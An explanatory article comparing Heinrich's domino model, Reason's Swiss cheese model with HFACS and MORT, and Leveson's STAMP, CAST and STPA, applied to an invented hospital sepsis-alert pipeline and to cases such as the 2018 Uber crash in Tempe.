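# Swiss-cheese and systems-theoretic accident models applied to AI-assisted decisions

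## What an AI-assisted decision pipeline is, and what an accident model does

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. It helps investigators decide what to look for after a loss and helps designers decide what to guard against. Engineers developed such models for factories, aircraft and chemical plants. Researchers now apply two of them to newer cases in which a person makes a decision using advice from software that has learned from data, and someone is harmed although no single part broke. James Reason's Swiss cheese model treats the harm as the result of a hazard passing through gaps in successive defences, while Nancy Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats it as the result of a failure to control how the system behaves. To use either model, an analyst first needs a description of the system in which the decision is made.

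### From data to decision and back

An AI-assisted decision pipeline is a chain that runs from data through a model, a threshold and a display to a person who acts, then back to the data through records of what happened. A hospital sepsis alert has all of these parts. Sepsis is a response to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early antibiotics save lives. The hospital example below is invented, but its parts match those of real systems.

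The data are the records of past patients, including pulse, temperature, laboratory results, and a label for whether each patient developed sepsis. The model is a statistical function, fitted to those records, that turns a current patient's readings into a risk score. For example, the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and its vendor reports that 731 US hospitals use it. Each hospital picks the threshold above which the software raises an alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed this model through 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one system and 37 in another.

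The next stage is the display. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes children's emergency departments where an on-screen alert interrupted the nurse's work and prompted clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle" about the patient. The nurse is the operator, the person who receives the output and decides or intervenes. The action may be a blood culture, antibiotics, a call to a doctor, or nothing. Whatever happens goes into the patient's record as an outcome, and the developer may later retrain the model on those records.

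In the hypothetical hospital, 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The model detects 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 patients.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

So 40 of 135 alerts are correct, about 30%. The share is low mostly because sepsis is rare. Patients without it outnumber patients with it by 19 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false alerts than correct ones, although the system catches most sepsis cases. The share was lower still in the four real health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, where between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, at a threshold that caught only 60% of cases.

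The table also counts patients, whereas a nurse deals with alerts, and the software scores each patient repeatedly. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, counted both ways in 31,951 hospitalisations, with the alerts hidden from staff. There were six false alerts for each true one when counted by hospitalisation, and 24 when counted by individual prediction. When they simulated a common remedy, muting the software for eight hours after each alert, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

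### Why accuracy does not give the number of patients harmed

The number of patients who come to harm also depends on how nurses respond to the model, which the table does not show. Suppose, still in the constructed example, that nurses without any software recognise 35 of the 50 sepsis patients in time. The hospital then installs the alert. In one scenario, nurses act on 36 of the 40 true alerts and check unflagged patients as carefully as before, so they also find 7 of the 10 patients the model missed. They treat 43 patients in time. In a worse scenario with the same model, weeks of false alarms have led nurses to dismiss many alerts, and they act on only 24 of the 40. They have also come to take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well, and they find only 2 of the 10. They treat 26 patients in time, nine fewer than with no software. The 95 false alerts also lead to needless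 antibiotics and take time away from other patients.

Capacity matters as well as attention. In an example from *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each request a service with probability 0.1, or 0.6 if the software flags them. Flagging the top 40 yields 30 requests on average (24 from flagged people and 6 from the rest). If there are 40 places, ten go unused, and the service should flag 60 people. If there are only 10 places and they go to requesters at random, people with less need take places from people with more, and the service should flag 30. The best threshold therefore depends on staffing and on how people respond, which are not properties of the model. In a simulation based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, care reached up to 22.8% more true cases with a model whose AUC was 0.806 than with one whose AUC was 0.826, when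 each used its own best threshold. This was the largest gap in the simulation, and the response rates were assumed, so the result shows that the ranking can reverse but not that it usually does.

Direct evidence about patients is scarcer. Of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three examined what happened in care as well as accuracy. One was a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% under usual care. This shows that alerts can help, but finding that out required a trial of the whole arrangement, including the nurses.

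### Automation bias

The worse plan above includes an instance of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. Mosier and colleagues introduced the phrase in work on pilots in simulated flight, and later researchers divided the resulting errors into two types (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009, *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*). An error of commission is following wrong advice despite better evidence, as when a nurse starts treatment on one of the 95 false alerts although the patient is plainly well. An error of omission is failing to act because no prompt came, as when a nurse passes over a feverish, confused patient who is one of the ten the system missed.

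Such a mistake is automation bias only if the nurse would have noticed the patient without the tool, and only a comparison with unaided work can show that. Many authors attribute the bias to "complacency", but Alberdi and colleagues object that the word blames the operator for what may be a fault of the tool. Operators need not be lazy to show the bias. Some know that a tool errs and still rely on it because a heavy workload forces them to save attention for other tasks. False prompts can also cause omissions even when the operator doesn't trust the tool, because dismissing each one leaves less time to search for what the tool missed. Training nurses to be more sceptical would do little to prevent these omissions.

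### What the records teach the next model

A pipeline diagram can easily omit the path from action back to data. Wong and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, labelled a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs had deteriorated. A patient with sepsis who never received those orders therefore counts as not having had it. In the constructed example, if three of the ten missed patients never get the orders, the records show 47 cases, of which the model caught 40. The share of recorded cases it caught rises from 80% to 85% because three patients went untreated, and the next round of training uses those three as examples of people without sepsis. Alerts may also prompt the orders that later confirm them. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates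 after the new model was introduced.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) classifies such arrangements as feedback loops. The self-fulfilling kind is the most troubling because the harm it causes can make the model look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival, and the model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The policy therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would have benefited, they die even sooner, and the model separates the two groups better than before. Conversely, when a model identifies high-risk patients for a treatment that works,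 fewer of them suffer the predicted outcome, so the model's measured performance can drop. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore keep the harmful model and withdraw the helpful one.

Even a simple improvement to a model's data can move harm from one group of patients to another. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) reports an experiment that added laboratory results to a clinical model's inputs. Patients who had these results rose in the ranking, which pushed down patients who had none. Among visits without laboratory results that ended in admission, the share caught was 72% to 80% lower in every racial group than with plain retraining. A fix to the alert list closed the gap, but none of the fixes to the model did.

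### Reliability and safety

Engineers distinguish reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified. A system is safe if, as a whole, it avoids losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected find unacceptable, such as death, injury or a wrongful debt. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, illustrates the difference with a valve. An engineer can test how reliably a valve opens and closes, but can't judge whether it is safe without knowing what plant it is in.

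Her best example is an English chemical reactor under computer control. The programmers had instructions that, if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did this. By coincidence, the catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow therefore stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents vented into the air. Every component had worked, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

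Greater reliability can even reduce safety. The textbook chapter *Safety* uses another of Leveson's examples, a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, it bursts at higher pressure and more violently. A thinner tank with a relief valve may protect people better.

Reliability is harder to define for learned software because there is no written specification for the component to meet. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that a set of training examples takes the specification's place, always incompletely, and that errors are inherent in such components. A sepsis model sold with a promised catch rate of 80% is performing as promised when it misses ten of fifty patients with sepsis. Accuracy still matters, since fewer misses mean fewer occasions for harm. But *Safety* sensibly concludes that designers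 should treat any learned model as an unreliable component and ask what the rest of the system does when the model errs.

### What an accident model is for, and the row of dominoes

To ask that question after a death, an investigator needs some prior idea of what counts as a cause. An accident model supplies that idea, and so determines which facts the investigator collects. Leveson's example is the American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon and turned the aircraft toward mountains. Nobody disputes these two events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of the link between them, including a hurried crew, charts and a computer database that used different identifiers, a display that gave no warning, poor training by the airline,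 and the lack of an international standard. Each fully explains the sequence. An investigator needs all seven to prevent another crash, even though the first is enough to assign blame.

The oldest widely known model is the chain of events. Herbert Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company, published it in 1931 after reviewing 75,000 injury and illness cases, 12,000 from insurance records and the rest from plant managers. Safety and Health Magazine's *Examining the foundation* reprints his first axiom, that "the occurrence of an injury invariably results from a completed sequence of factors". The five factors were ancestry and social environment, a fault in the person, an unsafe act or a mechanical or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. In his model, each factor sets off the next like a falling domino, and removing one stops the sequence. Heinrich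 attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts by people, 10% to unsafe physical conditions, and 2% to unpreventable causes.

A chain of events describes some accidents well. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a DC-10 airliner whose cargo door failed, after which the cabin floor collapsed, the hydraulics failed and the aircraft crashed. Leveson grants that such models work well for physical component failures in fairly simple systems. But she objects that a chain's starting point is arbitrary, and that a line of causes is poorly suited to showing feedback or slow decline. At the Bhopal pesticide plant in 1984, the trigger was a part left out during pipe washing, but years of cost cutting had degraded the plant so much that, she argues, something else would soon have set off the disaster.

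A death in the constructed hospital illustrates the difficulty. The domino model describes it as a sequence: low score, no alert, no bedside check, late antibiotics, death. The obvious domino to remove is the nurse's omission, but the low score was within the AI model's promised error rate, and the missing alert is not an event. The sequence also leaves out the false alarms that used up the nurse's attention, because they concerned other patients. For the same reason, it leaves out the earlier untreated patients whose records trained the AI model to treat people like this one as healthy.

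Reason and Leveson offer competing ways to overcome these limits, and authors usually contrast both with Heinrich, perhaps too readily. In *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, Busch (2019) found that a later school of safety writers seldom asked why Heinrich's ideas had made sense to him, and sometimes attributed claims to him that they could not substantiate. The domino image dates from 1934, according to a review of Busch's later book in OHS Professional (2021), and Heinrich thought that workers' unsafe acts were often failings of management.

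## Reason's Swiss cheese model

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, thought that investigators paid too much attention to the person who made the last mistake and too little to the defences that should have kept it from doing harm. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), a BMJ article for doctors, contains the version of his model that most people know. Dangerous technologies have many layers of defence, including engineered ones such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as surgeons and pilots, and procedures. Reason likened each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese because each has holes, though these holes keep opening, closing and moving. One hole rarely matters, since other slices stop the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard reach a victim.

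Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions, and thought that nearly all accidents involve both. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a slip, a mistake or a breach of procedure. Its effect is immediate and usually brief. At Chernobyl, operators broke the plant's procedures and switched off one safety system after another. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or writers of procedures created earlier, and it can lie dormant for years until it combines with other events. Some latent conditions, such as understaffing and fatigue, make errors more likely. Others, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, leave a lasting gap in a defence. The decision behind a latent condition need not have been a mistake. A hospital may have good reason to move a nurse from nights to a busy day shift, even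 though the move weakens the night ward.

The distinction is useful because a manager can notice a latent condition, such as an understaffed roster, before anyone dies, whereas it is hard to predict which slip a tired nurse will make. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamps where mosquitoes breed.

### From the 1990 book to the 2000 article

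*Good and bad reasons*, a history by Larouzee and Le Coze based partly on conversations with Reason, traces his interest in everyday errors to the early 1970s, when he spooned cat food into the teapot while making tea and feeding a noisy cat. He noticed that the error was not random, because the two tasks were similar and he was doing them at the same time. After the disasters of the 1980s, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, accident reports began to describe failings of organisations as well as of operators. In 1988 Reason proposed that organisations carry "resident pathogens", much as a body can carry the causes of heart disease long before a heart attack. He argued that the higher a person's rank, the more pathogens they could introduce.

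Reason developed the drawing with John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. Nuclear plants rely on "defence in depth", meaning successive safeguards against a catastrophe. In a pub one evening in 1987, Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason put holes in them. Reason published the result in his 1990 book *Human Error*. Its planes stood for the parts of a working organisation: senior decision-makers, line managers, preconditions such as trained staff and sound equipment, the work itself, and finally the defences.

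Meanwhile, the oil company Shell was funding safety research by a group at Leiden University. Willem Wagenaar, the psychologist Shell had first engaged, invited Reason to join. The group's method, Tripod, used indicators called General Failure Types, which Reason built into the next version of his diagram. By 1993 he had also added an arrow directly from management decisions to the defences, because he had concluded from reports on accidents such as Challenger that a catastrophe can happen without any active failure. This addition is useful for learned software, since a sepsis model can miss a patient while performing exactly as its vendor promised.

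Reason's 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, reduced the main diagram to hazards, defences and losses, and drew the causes of the weaknesses separately underneath. Reason also replaced the term "latent failures" with "latent conditions", after Wreathall pointed out that a decision can create a weakness without being an error. Sherwood Jones, in *Unpacking the blunt end*, considers this book more influential than Reason's 1990 book. In the 1997 book, Reason also wrote that the search for causes remote from the accident in time and place might have gone too far. Other writers later complained that investigators hunted for guilty managers when the main cause was an ordinary error by an operator.

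Rob Lee, then head of Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s. One of the 1990 diagrams had round holes. Reason adopted the image for the 2000 BMJ article because doctors knew less about accident research than pilots or nuclear engineers did, and he also simplified the diagram. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, compared the versions and found that the 2000 drawing omitted the causal pathways shown in 1997.

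### Defences or levels of an organisation

The name "Swiss cheese model" now refers to two different pictures. In the 2000 article, every slice is a defence, while in the 1990 diagram most of the planes are levels of an organisation and only the last is a set of defences.

Hospitals tend to use the first version. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US government's health-care quality agency, uses surgery on the wrong side of the body as its hazard. The slices include rules for marking left and right on X-rays, a protocol for signing the correct site with the patient present, and a check of that mark in the operating room. Military aviation tends to use the second version. Torch's *American vs Swiss cheese*, a US Air Force article on flying safety, lists the slices as organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves.

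Whether the slices represent defences or organisational levels affects what an analyst can do with the picture. A hazard travels through defences, and a manager can add another one. If the slices are levels, what travels through them is influence. For example, a budget cut leads to a poor roster, which leaves a nurse tired, and the nurse overlooks a patient. Supervision affects how well people do the work that might block an infection but does not block it directly, so adding another level of management would not obviously help.

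Perneger tested whether professionals agree on what the picture means. He showed Reason's 2000 drawing, without its labels, to people who work on health-care quality and analysed the answers of the 85 who said they knew it well. About 72% took a slice to be a barrier that protects patients, but only 31% recognised that an active error is one of the holes. Asked how to make care safer, 89% would plug a hole and 32% would add a slice. Overall they gave the expected answer to 66.5% of the statements, where guessing would have given 50%. The respondents were volunteers and Perneger decided which answers were correct, so the score means little. The disagreement among the respondents is more informative. Larouzee and Le Coze argue that loose interpretation helped the model succeed, because people with different training can use the same drawing. Loose interpretation probably did help make the model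 popular, but two analysts who apply it to the same death may be describing different things.

### The sepsis alert as a row of defences

In the earlier invented example, where a patient died after the hospital's software raised no alert, the hazard is untreated infection. The software supplies some of the defences, and the nurse and the physician, who were there before the hospital bought it, supply others. The table gives one plausible hole in each defence and a latent condition that could have produced it.

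| Defence | Hole | Latent condition behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | A missing blood test counts as a reassuring one | The developer trained the model at another hospital, where staff order that test for almost every sick patient |
| Threshold | The patient scores just below the alert line | Managers copied the threshold from a hospital with different patients |
| Display | The nurse has to open a separate screen to see a rising score | The designers planned for alerts and gave no thought to near misses |
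| Nurse | Nobody rechecks a patient without an alert | Thin night staffing, and weeks of false alarms |
| Physician | The doctor on call arrives late | One doctor covers four wards at night |
| Audit | The monthly review covers only patients who had alerts | The hospital bought the software without paying for anyone to look for missed cases |

A copied threshold is a realistic worry, given how widely the right setting varied between the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

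The table fits Reason's account well. Only the entries for the nurse and perhaps the physician could count as active failures, and even those had earlier causes. Most of the other weaknesses existed before the patient arrived, and a reviewer could have found them. An investigator working from the domino sequence might have looked no further than the nurse.

However, whether something counts as a hole depends on the hazard. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the ten patients the model missed but add to the 95 false alerts. If the hazard is needless antibiotics, the lower threshold is a hole. A diagram with one arrow and one hazard can't show that trade-off, so an analyst would need to draw a second stack of slices and compare the two.

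### HFACS

Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, praised Reason's theory but objected that it never defined what the holes are in everyday operations. They used findings from more than 300 naval aviation accidents to build HFACS, a checklist of causes based on the levels version of Reason's model. By 2000, analysts had applied it to about 1,000 military aviation accidents. HFACS had 17 categories at that time. The version in *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) has 19 because it includes the physical and the technological environment.

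An analyst normally takes each human cause from an investigator's finished report and assigns it to a category, working back from the unsafe act toward the organisation. For commercial aviation, six pilots did this for 1,020 accidents. Some of the rules depend on fine distinctions. A pilot's wrong response to a visual illusion counts as a perceptual error, but the illusion itself does not. Breaking the rules on rest before a flight counts as a failure of "personal readiness" rather than a "violation", because the breach happened outside the cockpit. If the analyst finds a routine violation, defined as a habitual breach that supervisors tolerate, they must also look for the supervisors who tolerated it.

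Here are all 19 categories, with possible findings from the hospital death.

| Level | Categories | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Decision errors; skill-based errors; perceptual errors; routine violations; exceptional violations | The nurse takes the lack of an alert to mean that the patient is well (decision error) |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states; adverse physiological states; physical or mental limitations; crew resource management; personal readiness; physical environment; technological environment | The software has produced weeks of false alerts (technological environment) |
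| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; failure to correct a known problem; supervisory violations | The roster leaves two nurses with thirty patients (planned inappropriate operations) |
| Organisational influences | Resource management; organisational climate; operational process | The hospital buys the software but does not test it on its own patients (resource management) |

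The choice of category can change the remedy. Suppose a ward rule requires nurses to check every patient every four hours, but everyone skips the check on busy nights. The nurse's omission is then a routine violation, and investigators turn to the ward manager. If the nurse did look at the chart but was too distracted to take in the numbers, the omission is a skill-based error, and investigators turn to workload or the display.

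HFACS covers automation, and Shappell and colleagues note that highly reliable automation can make pilots complacent while unreliable automation can lead them to stop using it. Yet they class complacency as an adverse mental state of the operator, the kind of blame Alberdi and colleagues objected to. The developer who trained the model on another hospital's records is even harder to classify, because the top level of HFACS is the operator's own organisation. Later users have extended HFACS above that level. *The Influence of Human-Organizational Factors on Falling Accidents From Historical Text Data* describes a version in which Reinach and Viale added "outside factors", where a software vendor would fit.

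Any count of HFACS categories also depends on the reports behind it, because analysts can only code causes that investigators recorded. In the commercial aviation study, most causes concerned the aircrew and the environment, and far fewer concerned supervision or the organisation. Managers may contribute less often, or investigators may have missed their contributions. Shappell and Wiegmann had already warned that safety professionals often overlook organisational errors.

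### A hybrid with MORT and human biases

Appicharla (2024) tries to bring machine learning into this tradition by combining the Swiss cheese model with an older method. *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, a paper for the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), is a desk study of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. It relies on public documents, chiefly the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

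The older method, the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT, 1973), is a standard fault tree, a diagram that starts from the loss and branches into the things that could have allowed it. At each branch the analyst judges whether a control was adequate or "less than adequate". Appicharla first identified the hazard (a collision) and the people exposed to it, then listed eight barriers, from federal policy on automated vehicles to the training and monitoring of the test operator. He compared the branches of the tree with the NTSB's evidence and recorded 14 observations. He used Reason's distinction between active and latent failures to guide his search for causes above the operator.

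Appicharla also drew on research on heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use when uncertain, and biases, the errors that follow. Someone using the availability heuristic, for instance, judges a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and so may leave out one that is out of sight. He concluded that such biases had contributed at every level, from the test operator to the policymakers who had set no common standard for road tests. He argued that safety cases, the documents in which developers argue that a system is safe enough to use, should cover the biases of the people who build and approve it.

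The paper's evidence for the biases is weak. Appicharla typically finds that a safeguard was missing and infers that the people responsible had a bias. But the documents mostly show what those people did, and cost or haste could explain many of the same gaps. Hindsight could also distort these inferences, as Appicharla acknowledges.

His observations on the software don't rely on guesses about anyone's state of mind. He notes that the NTSB did not examine the learning algorithms that misclassified the pedestrian, did not determine whether gaps in the training data were to blame, and did not ask Uber for that information. If he is right, the investigation traced latent conditions through management and regulation but did not look for them in the training data, where a learned component may well have them. He also rejects the assumption that a human can reliably oversee an algorithm, which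 matters for any pipeline that counts its operator as a defence.

### How the holes arise, and whether they line up by chance

Reason's 2000 article attributes the holes to active failures and latent conditions, but its drawing does not distinguish the two or connect a hole in one slice to a hole in another. Readers can easily conclude that the holes themselves are accidental. Perneger describes them as opening and closing at random and lining up "by chance".

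Reason's text does not support that reading well. He writes that the holes line up momentarily, and elsewhere in the article he says that mishaps are "far from being random", because the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. His swamp metaphor suggests the same thing, since one swamp breeds many mosquitoes.

In the sepsis example, the layers are more likely to fail together for shared reasons than by chance. Thin night staffing weakens the nurse's and the physician's checks at the same time. An elderly patient whose infection causes no fever may get a low score from the software and also look well to both of them. Lowering the software's alert threshold to catch more patients produces more false alarms, which make the nurse less likely to respond. These are dependent failures, which means the layers fail together more often than they would by chance. Multiplying their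 separate failure rates therefore underestimates the risk that they all fail.

The records count untreated sepsis patients as free of sepsis, so a hole in the audit widens a hole in the next version of the software, several slices back. The 2000 drawing has a single one-way arrow, which may help explain why *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* groups the model with Heinrich's dominoes as a chain of events. A diagram in a 1995 aviation book that Reason wrote with Lee and others is closer to the hospital's situation. It has double-headed arrows for feedback and describes an accident as a "loss of control" over risks. Larouzee and Le Coze know of no later publication that used it.

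## Leveson's STAMP and its two methods, STPA and CAST

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built an accident model that treats accidents as a loss of control. She began as a computer scientist, and in her first week of university teaching, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called to ask for help with "software safety" on a torpedo project, a subject she knew nothing about. In the preface to *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) recalls that by about 2000 she had become discouraged because engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She attributed this to the analyses' assumption that accidents happen because components fail.

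### Safety as a control problem

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although its legs, sensors and software all worked as specified. The software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected touchdown. But the legs also shook the sensors when they unfolded in mid-air, which produced a brief false signal. The software treated this as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for safety analysts, point out that engineers expected the false signals but nobody had written them into the software's requirements. One possible reason is that the engineers originally planned to start the software later, then started it earlier to even out the load on the processor.

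Leveson therefore treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from how components interact and that no component has by itself. The basic unit of her model is the safety constraint, a condition the system must satisfy to stay out of a hazardous state. Leveson explains that in the English chemical reactor, cooling water had to be flowing whenever catalyst entered, so the software always had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. The instruction to leave every control as it was after a fault did not enforce that constraint. In STAMP, an accident happens when the controls on a system fail to enforce its safety constraints. This can result from a broken part, an outside disturbance, or an interaction between parts that all work.

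Enforcing a constraint requires a controller, which may be a person, a machine or an organisation. Leveson, drawing on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, says a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to find out the system's state, and a model of the system. STAMP calls this model the process model, and it consists of the controller's assumptions about the system. A thermostat's process model may contain one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a very large one.

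Many accidents start when the process model no longer matches reality. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a signal showed operators only that power had reached a valve, but they took it to mean that the valve had moved. Anyone who supervises software also needs a model of how the software behaves. A nurse using a sepsis alert has to know both the patient's condition and which kinds of patients the alert tends to miss.

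### Levels of control, and drift

Leveson places controllers in a hierarchy of control that runs from the legislature through regulators and company managers to operators and equipment. Each level constrains the one below through laws, policies, budgets or rosters, and needs feedback on whether those constraints hold. System development and operation have separate hierarchies, which need to exchange information. For example, a vendor should tell a hospital which patients it trained its sepsis model on, and the hospital should tell the vendor which patients the model missed.

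Problems are common when two controllers share a task. Leveson cites a steel plant where a signal that told transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because two departments were each waiting for the other to repair it. Sepsis monitoring shared by a nurse and alert software could fail in the same way if the nurse relies on the software to detect sepsis and the software's designers rely on the nurse.

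Controls also weaken over time. Leveson takes this idea from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that people under pressure to save time and money keep adjusting how they work. Each adjustment makes sense locally, but together they move the organisation towards the limit of safe operation, as the cost cuts at Bhopal did. Rasmussen thought managers could predict this drift, and perhaps control it, because the pressure pushes in a consistent direction.

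Controls can become inadequate even if everyone follows procedure, when one part of a system changes and the rest does not. Designers of early pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in the doctor's office while the device was programmed, but doctors later implanted pacemakers in children. A hospital that moves a sepsis model to a new ward and keeps the old threshold takes a similar risk.

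### CAST: working back from an accident

Leveson and Thomas offer STAMP as an alternative to both the domino and Swiss-cheese models, and analysts apply it through two methods. They use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) after an accident. The analyst sets out the events just before the loss, identifies the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it, and draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The analyst then works upwards from the physical process, adding controllers as needed to explain why the control below them was inadequate.

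MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* demonstrates this on Comair flight 5191, which crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from a runway that was too short. Under aircraft failures, the analysis lists "None". For each controller above the aircraft, it records the controller's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the flaws in its process model, and the context that made its behaviour seem reasonable. The crew believed they were on runway 22 when they were on runway 26. It was dark, the two runways looked alike from the crew's position, and construction had changed the taxi route from the one on their chart.

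The levels above the crew explain why nobody corrected them. The airport had faxed a notice of the changes to the airline, but the airline left it out of the crew's papers, relying on the airport's recorded broadcast to carry such notices. The controllers did not include all of them. One tired controller was handling both tower and radar that night. The national air traffic organisation wanted two people for those jobs but had said so only verbally, and local managers took this as a preference.

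The method assumes that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, which is meant to guard against hindsight bias. Some of its entries are still guesses. For example, the analysis says the airline wrongly believed that its business tactics "had no connection to safety", which looks like an inference from what the airline did. Appicharla's inferences about bias in the Tempe crash have the same weakness.

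CAST can also be used to study harms other than crashes. In a master's thesis at MIT, Braden Brower used it to study the risk of suicide and substance abuse among US sailors during an aircraft carrier's overhaul.

### An STPA of the sepsis alert

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the method for finding hazards before anyone is hurt. It has four steps, which the invented hospital can illustrate. The hospital's software misses 10 of 50 patients with sepsis and raises 95 false alerts.

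**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system which losses they want to prevent, then lists the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas insist that it describe the whole system and be something its designers or operators can control. "The alert does not sound" is therefore a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard. The arrival of a patient with sepsis doesn't count either, since the hospital cannot prevent it. The hospital might list:

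- L-1: A patient dies or suffers lasting organ damage from sepsis.
- L-2: A patient suffers harm from a drug they did not need.
- H-1: A patient with sepsis is still without effective antibiotics an hour after the first signs. [L-1]
- H-2: A patient without a bacterial infection is receiving antibiotics. [L-2]

Inverting a hazard gives a system-level safety constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the hospital must get effective antibiotics to every patient with sepsis within an hour of the first signs. Because the list includes H-2, the analyst must also consider how a lower alert threshold would affect uninfected patients.

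The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers with commands going down and feedback coming up. An arrow means that a channel exists, not that anyone obeys the command or that the feedback is accurate.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Alert threshold, roster, ward rules | Monthly review of patients who had alerts |
| Physician | Start antibiotics, stop antibiotics, take a blood culture | Nurse's calls, chart, laboratory results |
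| Nurse | Bedside care and treatment | The patient's condition, alerts on the screen |

Drawing the structure can expose a flaw at once. Here the managers set the threshold but get feedback only on patients who had alerts, so they cannot tell how many patients the threshold misses.

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. It can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it when it is needed, gives it when doing so is hazardous, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The analyst records the source, type, control action and context, then adds the resulting hazard. The handbook's example is an aircraft's automatic brake controller (source) that provides (type) the brake command (control action) during a normal takeoff (context). The context matters because the same command is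 necessary on landing.

For the physician's command "start antibiotics", three of the four types apply.

| Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physician | does not give | the order to start antibiotics | when the patient has sepsis | H-1 |
| The physician | gives | the order to start antibiotics | when the patient has no bacterial infection | H-2 |
| The physician | gives too late | the order to start antibiotics | when a patient with sepsis first showed signs more than an hour ago | H-1 |

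The fourth type does not apply because "start" is a single instruction with no duration. Ending treatment too early belongs under the separate command "stop antibiotics". Ordering the wrong drug or too small a dose belongs to the second type, since the physician gives the command with the wrong content.

The context must be the patient's real condition, not the physician's belief about it. Beliefs come in at the last step, as possible causes. Each entry also converts directly into a constraint on the controller. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses such constraints to draft procedures for operators. The first row becomes "the physician must order antibiotics when the patient has sepsis", which gives a doctor little guidance beyond making the right decision. It is more useful to find out why a competent doctor might not give the order.

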